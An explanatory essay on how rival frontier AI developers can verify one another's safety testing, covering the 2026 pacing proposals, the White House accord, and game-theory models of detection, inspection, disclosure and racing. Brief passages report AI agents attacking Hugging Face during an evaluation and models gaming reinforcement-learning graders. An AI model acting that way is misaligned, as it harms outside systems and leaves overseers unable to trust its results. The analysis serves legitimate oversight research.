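# How AI developers can verify one another's safety conduct when each has reasons to hide it

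## What has to be verified, and why it is hidden

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains AI models near the current limit of capability. These developers promise the public, governments and sometimes one another that they will test models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and hold them back if something looks wrong. Verification gives one party evidence, beyond the other's word, that a safety claim is true or a commitment is being kept. This is difficult in AI because most of the relevant conduct takes place inside the developer, on computers it controls, and often involves models that nobody outside has used or heard of.

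Suppose two companies, A and B, promise each other to test every new model before their own staff start using it for work. Testing takes each of them, say, three weeks, during which the model could have been writing code for its successor. A finishes training a model in March and tests it. A cannot tell whether B does the same, because it has no list of B's models, cannot see B's test logs, and cannot find out when B's engineers first used a new model. In the summer B releases a product with a long safety report. The report describes tests, but A cannot tell from it whether B ran them before its staff began using the model, or whether B trained other models that it never tested. B knows just as little about A. Both may prefer that everyone test, but each has to decide whether to test without knowing what the other does, and knowing that a skipped test would probably go unnoticed.

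### Who can see what, from training to release

Development starts with pretraining, the long training run in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. At this stage the developer decides how much computation to use, which dangerous material to leave out of the data, whether to stop and test partly trained versions, and how well to protect the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Chip suppliers, cloud hosts and power companies know something about the size of the operation, but a rival can't learn from this what the machines are computing, let alone what the developer filtered out of the data.

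In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A poorly designed grader can reward cheating. The safety-relevant choices are the tasks, the graders, how far the model can reach beyond its test environment, and what staff do when they catch it gaming the score. Outsiders see almost none of this. This is one reason Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants outside evaluators to assess training pipelines as well as finished models. He runs Anthropic, itself a frontier developer.

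The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses a model inside the company, often before any public release. Employees use it to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. The developer has to decide whether to test the model first, what permissions to give it, who monitors its actions and when to switch it off. This stage is the hardest for a rival to follow because there are no customers to complain or experiment, and it is the stage A and B's promise covers. A problem may become known only when it affects someone else's systems. That happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, roughly 95 percent of those agents were running an internal research model.

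Outsiders can learn much more after a model is released, when anyone with an account can question it and the developer typically publishes a description of its tests. But such questioning, called black-box testing, reveals only how the model answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that finding latent risks also requires understanding the model's internals. Governments may get access earlier. Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) that a US order of June 2026 asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Competitors may not learn what officials find. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, described a new federal process for advanced AI, many details of which were still confidential.

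So outsiders see the most at the end of the cycle, long after A and B have kept or broken their promise.

### Hidden actions and hidden facts

Economists distinguish between hidden action and hidden information. Hidden action is conduct that the other parties to an agreement cannot observe directly, such as skipping a safety test. Hidden information is a fact that only one party knows, such as how capable its unreleased model is. The two call for different evidence. A developer needs something like a reliable log or a witness to show that it ran a test before its staff used the model, but showing how capable the model is requires someone to measure it. An inspector may confirm that a test took place without learning that the result was alarming.

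Transparency means making information available to others, whether or not they can check it. It is easy to mistake for verification, but a developer can publish a great deal that nobody else can verify. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei conceding that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball comments that page count and completeness are different measurements, which seems right. Verification is also possible with very little transparency. An assessor sworn to confidentiality could read B's logs and tell A only "yes". If A trusted the assessor, it would learn more about the promise from that answer than from any number of published pages.

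*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by researchers from more than two dozen institutions, concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

### What makes a claim verifiable

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) listed A's question about B among the problems it aimed to solve: how can a developer verify that its competitors will follow best practices and not cut corners to get ahead? Its answer starts with developers making verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements whose likely truth people can judge using evidence and arguments. This standard is looser than formal verification in computer science, which seeks a mathematical proof.

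How well B's side of the bargain can be verified depends on how B words it. "We take safety seriously" is compatible with anything B might do. "We test our models thoroughly before internal use" is better, but B could still interpret "thoroughly", "models" and "use" loosely. A more testable claim would be that between January and June, no employee outside the testing team ran any model above a stated size until a named set of tests had finished on that same version. That claim would be false if even one such employee ran a model early, and access records, dated test results and interviews with engineers could all provide evidence for or against it.

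Even so, perfect records for five models would not show that B kept its promise. The promise covered "any" model, so A also needs some reason to believe that B has no sixth model.

Brundage and colleagues sort the possible remedies into institutions, software and hardware. Institutional remedies include third-party audits, exercises in which a team attacks the system to find its weaknesses, payments to people who report flaws, and the sharing of incidents. Software remedies include audit trails (records of what happened during development and deployment), methods for interpreting a model's internal workings, and techniques that protect private data. Hardware remedies include secure chips and precise measurement of computing power. For A and B, these would work together. An auditor would read the records, and an accurate account of how B used its computing power would make it harder for B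 to hide a sixth model.

They write that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. If A learns that B broke its promise and nothing happens as a result, the discovery does not improve safety much.

### Rivals, assessors and states

In the example so far, two companies deal with each other directly. Each is the party most interested in the other's conduct and also the one the other would be least willing to let inspect it.

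An outside assessor, such as a research organisation, an audit firm or a government body, can therefore see things that a competitor cannot, but the company it examines usually controls the terms of the assessment. Leicht complains in *send them in* that American developers have neither a mandate nor an incentive to grant even minimal outside access. A rival who relies on an assessor's report has to ask what the assessor could look at, who paid for the work and what the assessor was free to publish.

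Two states usually have no court or regulator that both accept. A government that wants to keep an agreement about AI must first find out what its own companies are doing, so any treaty between, say, the United States and China would depend on assessors working inside companies in both countries. Each government would then have to convince the other that its domestic assessors had done their job, without letting foreign inspectors take the technology. A state may also be running secret projects of its own.

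### Good and bad reasons for keeping quiet

Some of the secrecy is legitimate. Every additional person with deep access to a model is another route by which someone might steal it. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) says this worry makes many developers hesitant to give evaluators such access. It adds that evaluators need privacy too, since without it others may find it hard to trust the results. A developer that can read the test questions in advance can prepare the model for them.

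Protecting trade secrets is another honest reason for secrecy. A would learn from B's test logs whether B tested, but also how B trains its models and where those methods fail. A third reason is the risk of misuse, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone break into a network or culture a pathogen is partly a set of instructions.

A developer may also have strategic reasons for secrecy. If it is ahead of its rivals, it may want to hide this so that they do not speed up and regulators do not take an interest. If it is behind, it may want to hide this from investors, customers and the engineers it hopes to hire. It may also want to hide a lapse, such as a skipped test.

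An honest refusal to share information looks the same to outsiders as a dishonest one. A careful company and a company with something to hide would both say, "We cannot share this for security reasons." Redaction, the removal of passages from a report before others may read it, creates the same problem. Requiring developers to disclose everything would settle the doubt, but it would also help anyone trying to steal or copy their work. A good verification method would have to establish the one fact at issue and reveal as little else as possible.

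### How the question became practical in 2026

Brundage and colleagues based their report on ideas from a workshop held in April 2019. On 12 September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading developer, put the same problem at the centre of a public plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that a more capable swarm of similarly misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take adequate time to make models safe, rather than halt training, and that third parties would confirm they had done so.

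His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the developer) ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess the training process. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any pacing commitment and compares it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to it at once, without waiting for others.
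2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law, antitrust law in particular, stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent possible.

The second step would create much more to verify than the first. Holland & Knight explain that an agreement might set capability checkpoints, at which a model that can do X must pass safety certifications Y and Z before the developer continues. They also report Amodei's suggestion that companies might limit training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. All three belong to the stages that outsiders see least. Amodei evidently knows this, since he expects voluntary standard-setting to go better with permanent evaluators in place, as quoted in The Indian Express's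 *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The heads of other AI companies responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would make verification harder, because outsiders could learn less about a company's capabilities from its released products. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, and that both President Trump and the Chinese side reacted coldly.

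On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. According to the clauses printed in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and empower an internal team to check that monitoring. It is also to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work as intended. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

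The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI Accord* (National Law Review) points out that the accord provides no penalties and no supervising agency, names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they must test. *US AI accord* (Business Standard) notes that there is also no common testing method. It also matters for A and B that an auditor who asks whether controls work "as intended" measures a company against its own intentions, so a company with modest intentions can pass. The auditor's findings go to that company's board, and none of the four clauses sends them to a competitor, though the signatories did agree to meet regularly about standards.

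In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He now proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its successors in a self-reinforcing loop), and pacing. The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditor could be hired a month before the standards are in place.

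## Theory: how much detection cooperation needs

An auditor who sometimes misses a skipped test can still keep A and B to their promise. A company will keep testing if the chance of being caught, multiplied by what it would then lose, is greater than what it would gain by cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to quantify this tradeoff.

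### The detection threshold

Suppose that every three months, companies A and B each choose whether to test new models before staff use them or skip the tests and put the models to work at once. If both test, each gets a benefit of 2. If both skip, each gets 0, because neither gains on the other and everyone runs more risk. If only one skips, it gets 6 and the other loses 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In any single period, each company does better by skipping, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both test than if both skip.

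Repetition can change the answer. Let both companies test until one catches the other cheating, and then stop testing for good. Four quantities now matter:

- g is the gain per period from cheating, here 6 − 2 = 4.
- l is the loss per period once cooperation ends, here 2 − 0 = 2.
- q is the detection probability, the chance that a violation comes to light within the period.
- d is the weight on the next period. At d = 0.9, a benefit three months from now counts for nine tenths of the same benefit today.

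A company that cheats once gains g immediately. With probability q it then loses l in every later period. The first of those losses counts for dl, the next for d²l, and so on, which adds up to dl/(1 − d). Cheating therefore does not pay if q × dl/(1 − d) is at least g, or, rearranged:

q ≥ g(1 − d)/(dl)

The threshold is the same for a company that plans to cheat in every period until it is caught, because each violation is the same gamble.

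At d = 0.9 the later losses add up to 18, so the threshold is 4/18, or about 22 percent. An auditor could miss more than three quarters of violations, and a developer would still expect to lose by cheating.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of an audit that would exceed the required 22 percent chance of detection. The auditor of a company that handles personal data inspects 8 of 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time, so the chance of catching any given fault is 32 percent. Over three yearly audits, that chance rises to about 69 percent, but only if the fault is still there when the auditor returns. A test that B skipped in March may leave little trace by the following year.

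### When the race seems nearly over

At d = 0.6 the later losses add up to only 3, which is less than the gain of 4. The formula gives a threshold of 133 percent, so even certain detection would not stop a company from cheating. With these payoffs, the same is true whenever d is below 2/3.

Few companies would discount the next quarter by 40 percent for ordinary financial reasons, but d also includes the chance that there will be no next period worth caring about. If that is the only reason for discounting, a company with d = 0.9 expects the race to last ten periods on average, counting the present one, and a company with d = 0.6 expects two and a half. If both companies knew which period was the last, cooperation would fail in every period. Neither would have anything to lose by cheating in the last period, so neither could deter cheating in the period before by threatening to retaliate,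 and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that if AI progresses very fast, responsible development may resemble a game played once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. They also regard the idea of a definite finishing line as speculative, and think developers may simply keep trying to stay ahead of one another.

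The threshold, though, depends on what the companies believe. If B thinks that its next model will do most of its research and that no rival will catch up afterwards, it has little reason to fear the end of cooperation next year, even if that belief is wrong. If A merely suspects that B believes this, A has a reason to doubt B's promise, whether or not A believes it too.

Faster detection helps to some extent. Suppose the auditor reports every six weeks instead of every three months, and gains and losses build up evenly over time. Then g and l both halve, d rises from 0.6 to its square root, about 0.77, and the threshold falls from an impossible 133 percent to 58 percent. This is an argument for embedded evaluators over ones who visit once a year, but it fails if a single skipped test delivers the whole advantage at once.

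### What an alarm is worth

So far we have assumed that the auditor sometimes misses violations but never accuses an honest company. Real checks also produce false alarms. For example, a log may be incomplete because a server failed, or an engineer may have opened a new model for a reason the promise allowed.

Take an auditor who catches 90 percent of cheats and wrongly accuses 5 percent of honest developers, and suppose that 5 percent of developers cheat. Out of 1,000 checks, 50 concern cheats and produce 45 correct alarms. The other 950 concern honest developers and produce about 47 false ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once one has seen its effect, puts this as follows:

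P(cheating, given an alarm) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 49 percent

So an alarm is right only about half the time, even though the auditor sounds quite accurate. A pass is much more reliable, since only about one in 180 developers who pass the check has cheated. A second alarm from an independent check would raise the probability of cheating to about 94 percent, which suggests that a first alarm should lead to a closer look. The second check has to be independent because two auditors who read the same incomplete log will probably make the same mistake.

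When deterrence works, a larger share of alarms are false. If only 1 percent of developers cheat, about 15 percent of the same auditor's alarms are correct, and if nobody cheats, all of them are false.

### Punishing bad luck

It would then seem unfair ever to act on an alarm. But if A and B always forgave each other, cheating would be safe.

*Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1982; published in *Econometrica*, 1984) models this problem in cartels. The firms agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price means that someone cheated or that demand fell. The firms therefore agree in advance that if the price drops below a trigger level, they will all produce as they would without an agreement for a set number of periods, then resume cooperation. In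 equilibrium (a state in which no firm gains by changing course alone), no firm cheats, so the price falls below the trigger only when demand is weak. The firms know this but still have to suspend cooperation, because a firm that expected the others to overlook a low price would overproduce and blame the market.

The same logic works for A and B. Suppose that in a period when both are honest, an alarm nevertheless goes off with probability α. If any alarm ends cooperation for good, the condition becomes:

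q ≥ α + g(1 − d + dα)/(dl)

With α at 5 percent and d at 0.9, the detection rate they need rises from 22 percent to about 37 percent. Cooperation lasts only 20 periods on average before a false alarm ends it, so two honest companies lose 31 percent of what cooperation would otherwise be worth. A temporary punishment reduces this loss. If the auditor catches 90 percent of violations, the shortest suspension that deters cheating is four periods, and the loss from false alarms falls to 13 percent.

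In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) showed that the best symmetric arrangements in this model can use just two levels of output and a rule specifying which prices lead to each. A safety agreement might likewise need only two states, normal and suspended, and a clear rule for moving between them.

A price war mostly benefits customers, as Askell and colleagues note, but when two AI developers punish each other by skipping safety tests, the public bears much of the risk. A safety agreement therefore needs some other punishment, such as a fine or an enforced delay for the offender.

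### Why some cheating persists under inspection

The calculations above treat q as fixed, but an inspector has to decide how often to inspect, and each inspection costs money. Game theorists have studied this choice since the 1960s, when arms control researchers took it up. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the work, which has spread to accounting, insurance and environmental protection.

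Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, begins with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger can pay the fare or risk the fine, and the operator can check the passenger or save the cost of checking. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the operator always checks, everyone pays and checking is a waste of money. If it therefore stops checking, people stop paying, and then checking becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent:

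- The passenger is indifferent when the fare equals the inspection rate times the fine, so the inspection rate is fare/fine.
- The operator is indifferent when the cost of a check equals the violation rate times the fine, so the violation rate is cost/fine.

In an AI example, suppose that a test costs B $3 million in lost time, the penalty for skipping it is $60 million, and an inspection costs $1.5 million and always reveals whether B ran the test. The inspector then checks 5 percent of the time, and B skips 2.5 percent of its tests. Some cheating persists because the inspector would have no reason to check if B never skipped a test.

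In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, whereas in the model's equilibrium the fines would exactly cover the cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors before being checked. A developer that can tell when its auditor is coming has the same advantage.

A larger penalty may not reduce cheating. It does in the Munich game, but only because the inspector keeps the fine and so has more reason to look. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) studies a game in which one AI system solves tasks and another audits it. There a larger penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium rate of auditing, while the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Inspection theorists call this the paradox of penalties. If the inspector earns a fixed salary, a harsher fine on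 developers might lead to fewer inspections and just as much cheating.

The inspector's earnings therefore matter a great deal. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model a market in which AI companies must submit to private regulators. A regulator can pay for good evaluation tools, which give it some chance of catching unsafe development, or save the money and catch nothing. The companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how safe to be. If the better regulators catch unsafe development often enough, companies switch to safe development.

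Bova and colleagues warn against paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. If companies behave well whenever they see a good regulator, that regulator catches nobody and earns nothing on its investment. They recommend paying a regulator unless it turns out to have missed unsafe conduct it should have caught. The weakness of this rule is that somebody has to discover what the regulator missed, and they accept that the government would need strong monitoring of its own. They also find that stronger deterrence tends to slow companies down where the risks are low. Under the White House accord, developers hire their own auditors, so neither payment rule applies.

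Commitment is another solution. In a second model, Avenhaus considers a state that has signed an arms treaty. If there are no false alarms, the state complies when the detection probability exceeds gain/(gain + sanction), where the gain is what it gets from an undetected violation. If the sanction is nine times the gain, any detection probability above 10 percent is enough.

This result fails when verification can produce false alarms and the inspector is free not to verify. An inspector who expected full compliance would expect verification to produce only false alarms, so it would stop verifying. The inspector can solve this by committing to verify every time and announcing beforehand how sensitive its test will be. A more sensitive test catches more violations but also produces more false alarms. In equilibrium, the inspector chooses the sensitivity at which the state would do equally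 well by cheating or complying, and the state complies.

Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds something similar for a limited number of inspections spread over time. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. That last condition matters because a developer that knows it has had its last inspection is in much the same position as one that thinks the race is over.

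### Which signals are worth using

Besides using an auditor's report, A could watch B's release dates, purchases of computing power and publications. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives a rule for deciding which of these sources to use. It studies an employer who pays a worker whose effort she cannot observe. She sees the result, which depends on both effort and luck. An additional signal can make both of them better off if and only if it provides information about the worker's effort that the result does not.

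Formally, let x be the result, y the signal and a the action. The signal adds nothing when the joint probability of x and y splits into two parts:

f(x, y; a) = k(x, y) × h(x, a)

The first part does not depend on the action a, and the second does not contain the signal y, so once the employer has seen x, she can learn nothing more about a from y. If B would publish the same 300-page safety report whether or not it tested on time, the report is not evidence of whether it did.

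A signal can be useful even if it isn't about effort. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose machine breaks down. Knowing whether he maintained the part that failed helps the owner avoid penalising him for bad luck. Similarly, suppose B releases a model suspiciously soon after training it. A record showing that B's new data centre opened early isn't direct evidence about testing, but it gives A a more innocent explanation for the speed.

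Holmstrom finds that any informative signal has some value, however noisy, provided it costs nothing to get and use. The signal stays informative even if the employer checks it only at random or only after a bad result. If a check reveals the action exactly and the contract allows heavy penalties, an arbitrarily small chance of checking is enough. His result doesn't show how valuable a given signal is, which anyone paying for audits would want to know.

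*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* points out that the original proof considers only small changes in effort. Skipping a test altogether is a large change, so it makes more sense for A to compare how likely a signal is if B tested with how likely it is if B did not. The alarm in the earlier example is 18 times as likely if B cheated (90 percent versus 5 percent), while the 300-page report is equally likely either way.

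### Five things that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues approach the problem from the payoffs. In their model a company cooperates if it expects more from cooperating than from defecting, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, all of which have a counterpart in the case of A and B:

| Factor | Meaning for A | Place in the repeated game |
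|---|---|---|
| High Trust | A is confident that B will test | A's belief that q is high enough to deter B |
| Shared Upside | It is worth more to A if both test | Raises l and lowers g |
| Low Exposure | A loses little if it tests and B skips | Absent from the threshold; affects whether A dares to take part |
| Low Advantage | A gains little by skipping while B tests | Lowers g |
| Shared Downside | It is worse for A if both skip | Raises l |

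In a single round of this game, trusting B does not give A a reason to test. If A thinks that B will test with probability p, it expects 2p − 3(1 − p) from testing and 6p from skipping, and 6p is larger for every p. Trust matters once there are future rounds to lose, and detection supports it. A can believe B's promise to test because A can see that breaking it would leave B worse off.

Low Exposure does not affect the threshold, which depends on a company's temptation to cheat rather than the harm it suffers when another company cheats. Detection also reduces that harm. If B skips every test, A finds out after 1/q periods on average. With q at 22 percent, that is four or five periods, and A loses 3 in each. A cautious company might therefore want much better monitoring than the minimum that deters its rival.

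Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are nearly tied, since saving a little time could then decide who is ahead. This corresponds to a larger g in the formula.

### Where the assumptions may fail

All these calculations assume that somebody knows the payoffs. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether AI operators have removed people's data from their models, assumes that the auditor knows how the model responds to such removal, for instance from official registries. A has no registry of how much time B would save by skipping a test. The threshold is sensitive to errors in these payoffs. At d = 0.9, if B's gain is really 8 instead of 4, the necessary detection rate doubles to 44 percent, and if B also loses only 1 when cooperation ends, it doubles again to 89 percent. B could tell A the true figures, but information about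 a rival's position can change how hard companies race.

Even known payoffs may not determine behaviour. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports an evolutionary model of an AI race, in which successful strategies spread. The model predicts unsafe play 98 percent of the time at medium risk and 1.9 percent at high risk. A Qwen language model never played unsafe at any risk level when the game had a technology storyline, but its rate of unsafe play ranged up to about 33 percent under other storylines with the same payoffs. A language model is poor evidence about how a company's board would act, but the result shows how much the description of a game can matter. In a related experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were more likely to play unsafe when their rival's last choice had been unsafe.

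Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis has shortcomings because cooperation comes in degrees, a company may underinvest in safety without meaning to, and it may be unclear whether a company has kept an agreement. The last problem matters most for verification because even a good auditor cannot settle a dispute over a loosely worded promise.

The threat also has to be believable. After catching B, A would have to punish it by skipping its own safety tests, which may alarm A's staff and customers and break the law. Both companies would be better off forgiving the offence and starting again, and if B foresees this, it has little to fear. The worse it would be for both to stop testing, the larger l is in the model, but the harder it is to believe that A would carry out the threat.

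Bova and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming a government strong enough to make every company work with a regulator, and a penalty that slows the offender down. The White House accord and most agreements between states lack such an enforcer. An outside penalty would help most where repetition alone fails to deter cheating. At d = 0.6, a cheat gains 4 and loses only 3 when cooperation ends. An immediate fine of 5 would raise the loss to 8, so a detection rate of 50 percent would be enough. The fine has to come quickly, because a company that expects the race to be over within a year will hardly worry about what a court might order in three years.

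## Theory: when rivals reveal what they know

A developer with a good safety record has a reason to prove it even if no auditor asks. Once it does, its competitors' silence starts to look suspicious. In the simplest models, this pressure is strong enough to make inspections unnecessary.

### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose four developers have each measured the share of dangerous requests their safeguards block. The figure is 90 percent for A, 70 for B, 30 for C and 20 for D. A government department wants to buy from all of them and will pay each $1 million for every percentage point of dangerous requests it expects that developer's safeguards to block. It knows the four scores but not which developer has which. A developer can prove its score at no cost or keep quiet, but it can't fake a result.

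If all four keep quiet, the department expects 52.5 percent from each, so A does better by proving its 90. The other three average 40, so B proves its 70. C and D average 25, so C proves its 30. The department then knows D's score whether or not D publishes it.

Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version and noted that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's model, a salesman can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. Because he can always reveal everything, he conceals something only if the buyer will then be at least as optimistic as the full facts would make him. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if concealment never makes them too low, it can't make them too high either, and the salesman gains nothing by it. In equilibrium the buyer assumes the worst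 about anything withheld, and the salesman discloses everything that matters.

If AI developers were in this position, A would only have to notice what B had failed to prove. But Milgrom's result requires a buyer who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as each separate fact. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable results the buyer can take in, and the buyer infers that the unreported results are no better than the worst reported one. A regulator with a week to read a long safety report faces much the same limit.

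### Why some results stay private

Unravelling can stop early if disclosure is costly, for example because rivals learn from what a company publishes. Robert Verrecchia modelled this case in 1983. Suppose publishing costs each of the four developers $15 million in lost advantage. A and B still publish, and are left with $75 million and $55 million. C stays quiet, because publishing would leave it with $15 million, while the department can't distinguish a silent C from D and pays it $25 million. If publishing cost $60 million, nobody would publish. According to *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001), Verrecchia found that a higher cost raises the score above which firms disclose, while more precise information lowers it, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more.

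Suppose, for example, that B has measured how much its model helps a beginner break into a network. The result is acceptable, and everyone knows that B ran the test, but a convincing report would show competitors how B trains its safeguards. B therefore says nothing. It might report the result if it had a way to prove it that revealed less, such as an assessor who confirms only the score.

Unravelling also fails if outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this to explain why managers withhold forecasts whose release would not harm their business. Suppose there are 80 developers, 20 at each of the four scores, and half of each group has never run the test. Publishing is again free. The 40 untested developers have nothing to publish, and their true scores average 52.5. If the 20 tested developers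 with scores of 30 and 20 also stay silent, the silent group averages about 43. That is more than those 20 could get by publishing, so they stay silent, while the developers that measured 70 or 90 publish.

Here B might publish nothing about whether its model can copy itself to another computer, and A would not know whether B had a bad result or had never checked. A would need to know that B had run the test, for instance because a rule required every developer to run it by a certain date. Making the result easier to prove would not help.

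A rule that required developers to publish results but not to run tests could make matters worse by discouraging testing. In the example, an untested developer expects about 62 if it runs the test, because it can hide a bad score, and 43 if it doesn't. If it had to publish any result, it could expect 52.5 from testing and the same from not testing, because its silence would now show that it had no result to hide. The sale would then give it no reason to run even a cheap test.

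In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) modeled both failures in a stock market. In each case the manager discloses only sufficiently good news, so a regulator who sees only that the bad results are missing can't tell which remedy is needed.

Some companies would rather others not have accurate information about them. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers cases such as a contractor whose client, on learning his true costs, would pay him just enough to get him to take the job. In some equilibria, people in his position are worse off than if they had no evidence to disclose. Similarly, if B proved that it could afford six months of testing, a regulator might demand six months.

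### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

The department only wanted to know how safe each developer was. A rival would also use what it learned to decide how hard to race, and this can make more knowledge harmful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) show how in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and three other quantities matter:

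- c is a team's capability. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A high µ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival, also from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest c − s wins. With probability s, it builds a successful AI, which is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to all. When e = 1, a rival's success is worth as little to a team as a disaster.

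In an example with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2. In the first case, neither team knows any capability, even its own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. Giving up that safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), which equals 1 here, so both teams take every precaution and there is no risk.

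If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), or c/2 in this example. The least capable teams take the fewest precautions, and the overall probability of disaster is 33 percent.

If all teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety is s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the capability gap between the two best teams. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up could profitably overtake it by cutting its own precautions. The overall probability of disaster rises to 42 percent.

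These averages combine two opposite effects. Suppose A's capability is 1.5 and B's is 1.2. If each company knows only its own capability, A wins with a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent risk. If both companies know both numbers, A has to reduce its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 70 percent. But if B's capability is only 0.3 and A knows this, A can take every precaution, and the risk falls from 25 percent to zero.

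With lower enmity, the risk can instead be lower when capabilities are public. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, it is 67 percent if capabilities are public and 78 percent if they are private. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers that have since trained several generations of models can hardly return to it.

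### How much a small lead is worth

In this model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states race, and if kᵢ is state i's capability minus its safety, it wins with probability:

P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

The number m measures how strongly a lead affects who wins. A developer with a lead of 0.3 wins 65 percent of the time at m = 2 and 95 percent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

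This assumption determines whether information helps. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that. At m = 6, a lead of 0.3 wins about 86 percent of the time. When m is low, luck plays a large part, so two states that discover they are close gain little by cutting corners. Public knowledge stops a state that is far behind from taking desperate risks. When m is so high that a tiny lead settles the race, close rivals have a strong incentive to give up safety for that lead.

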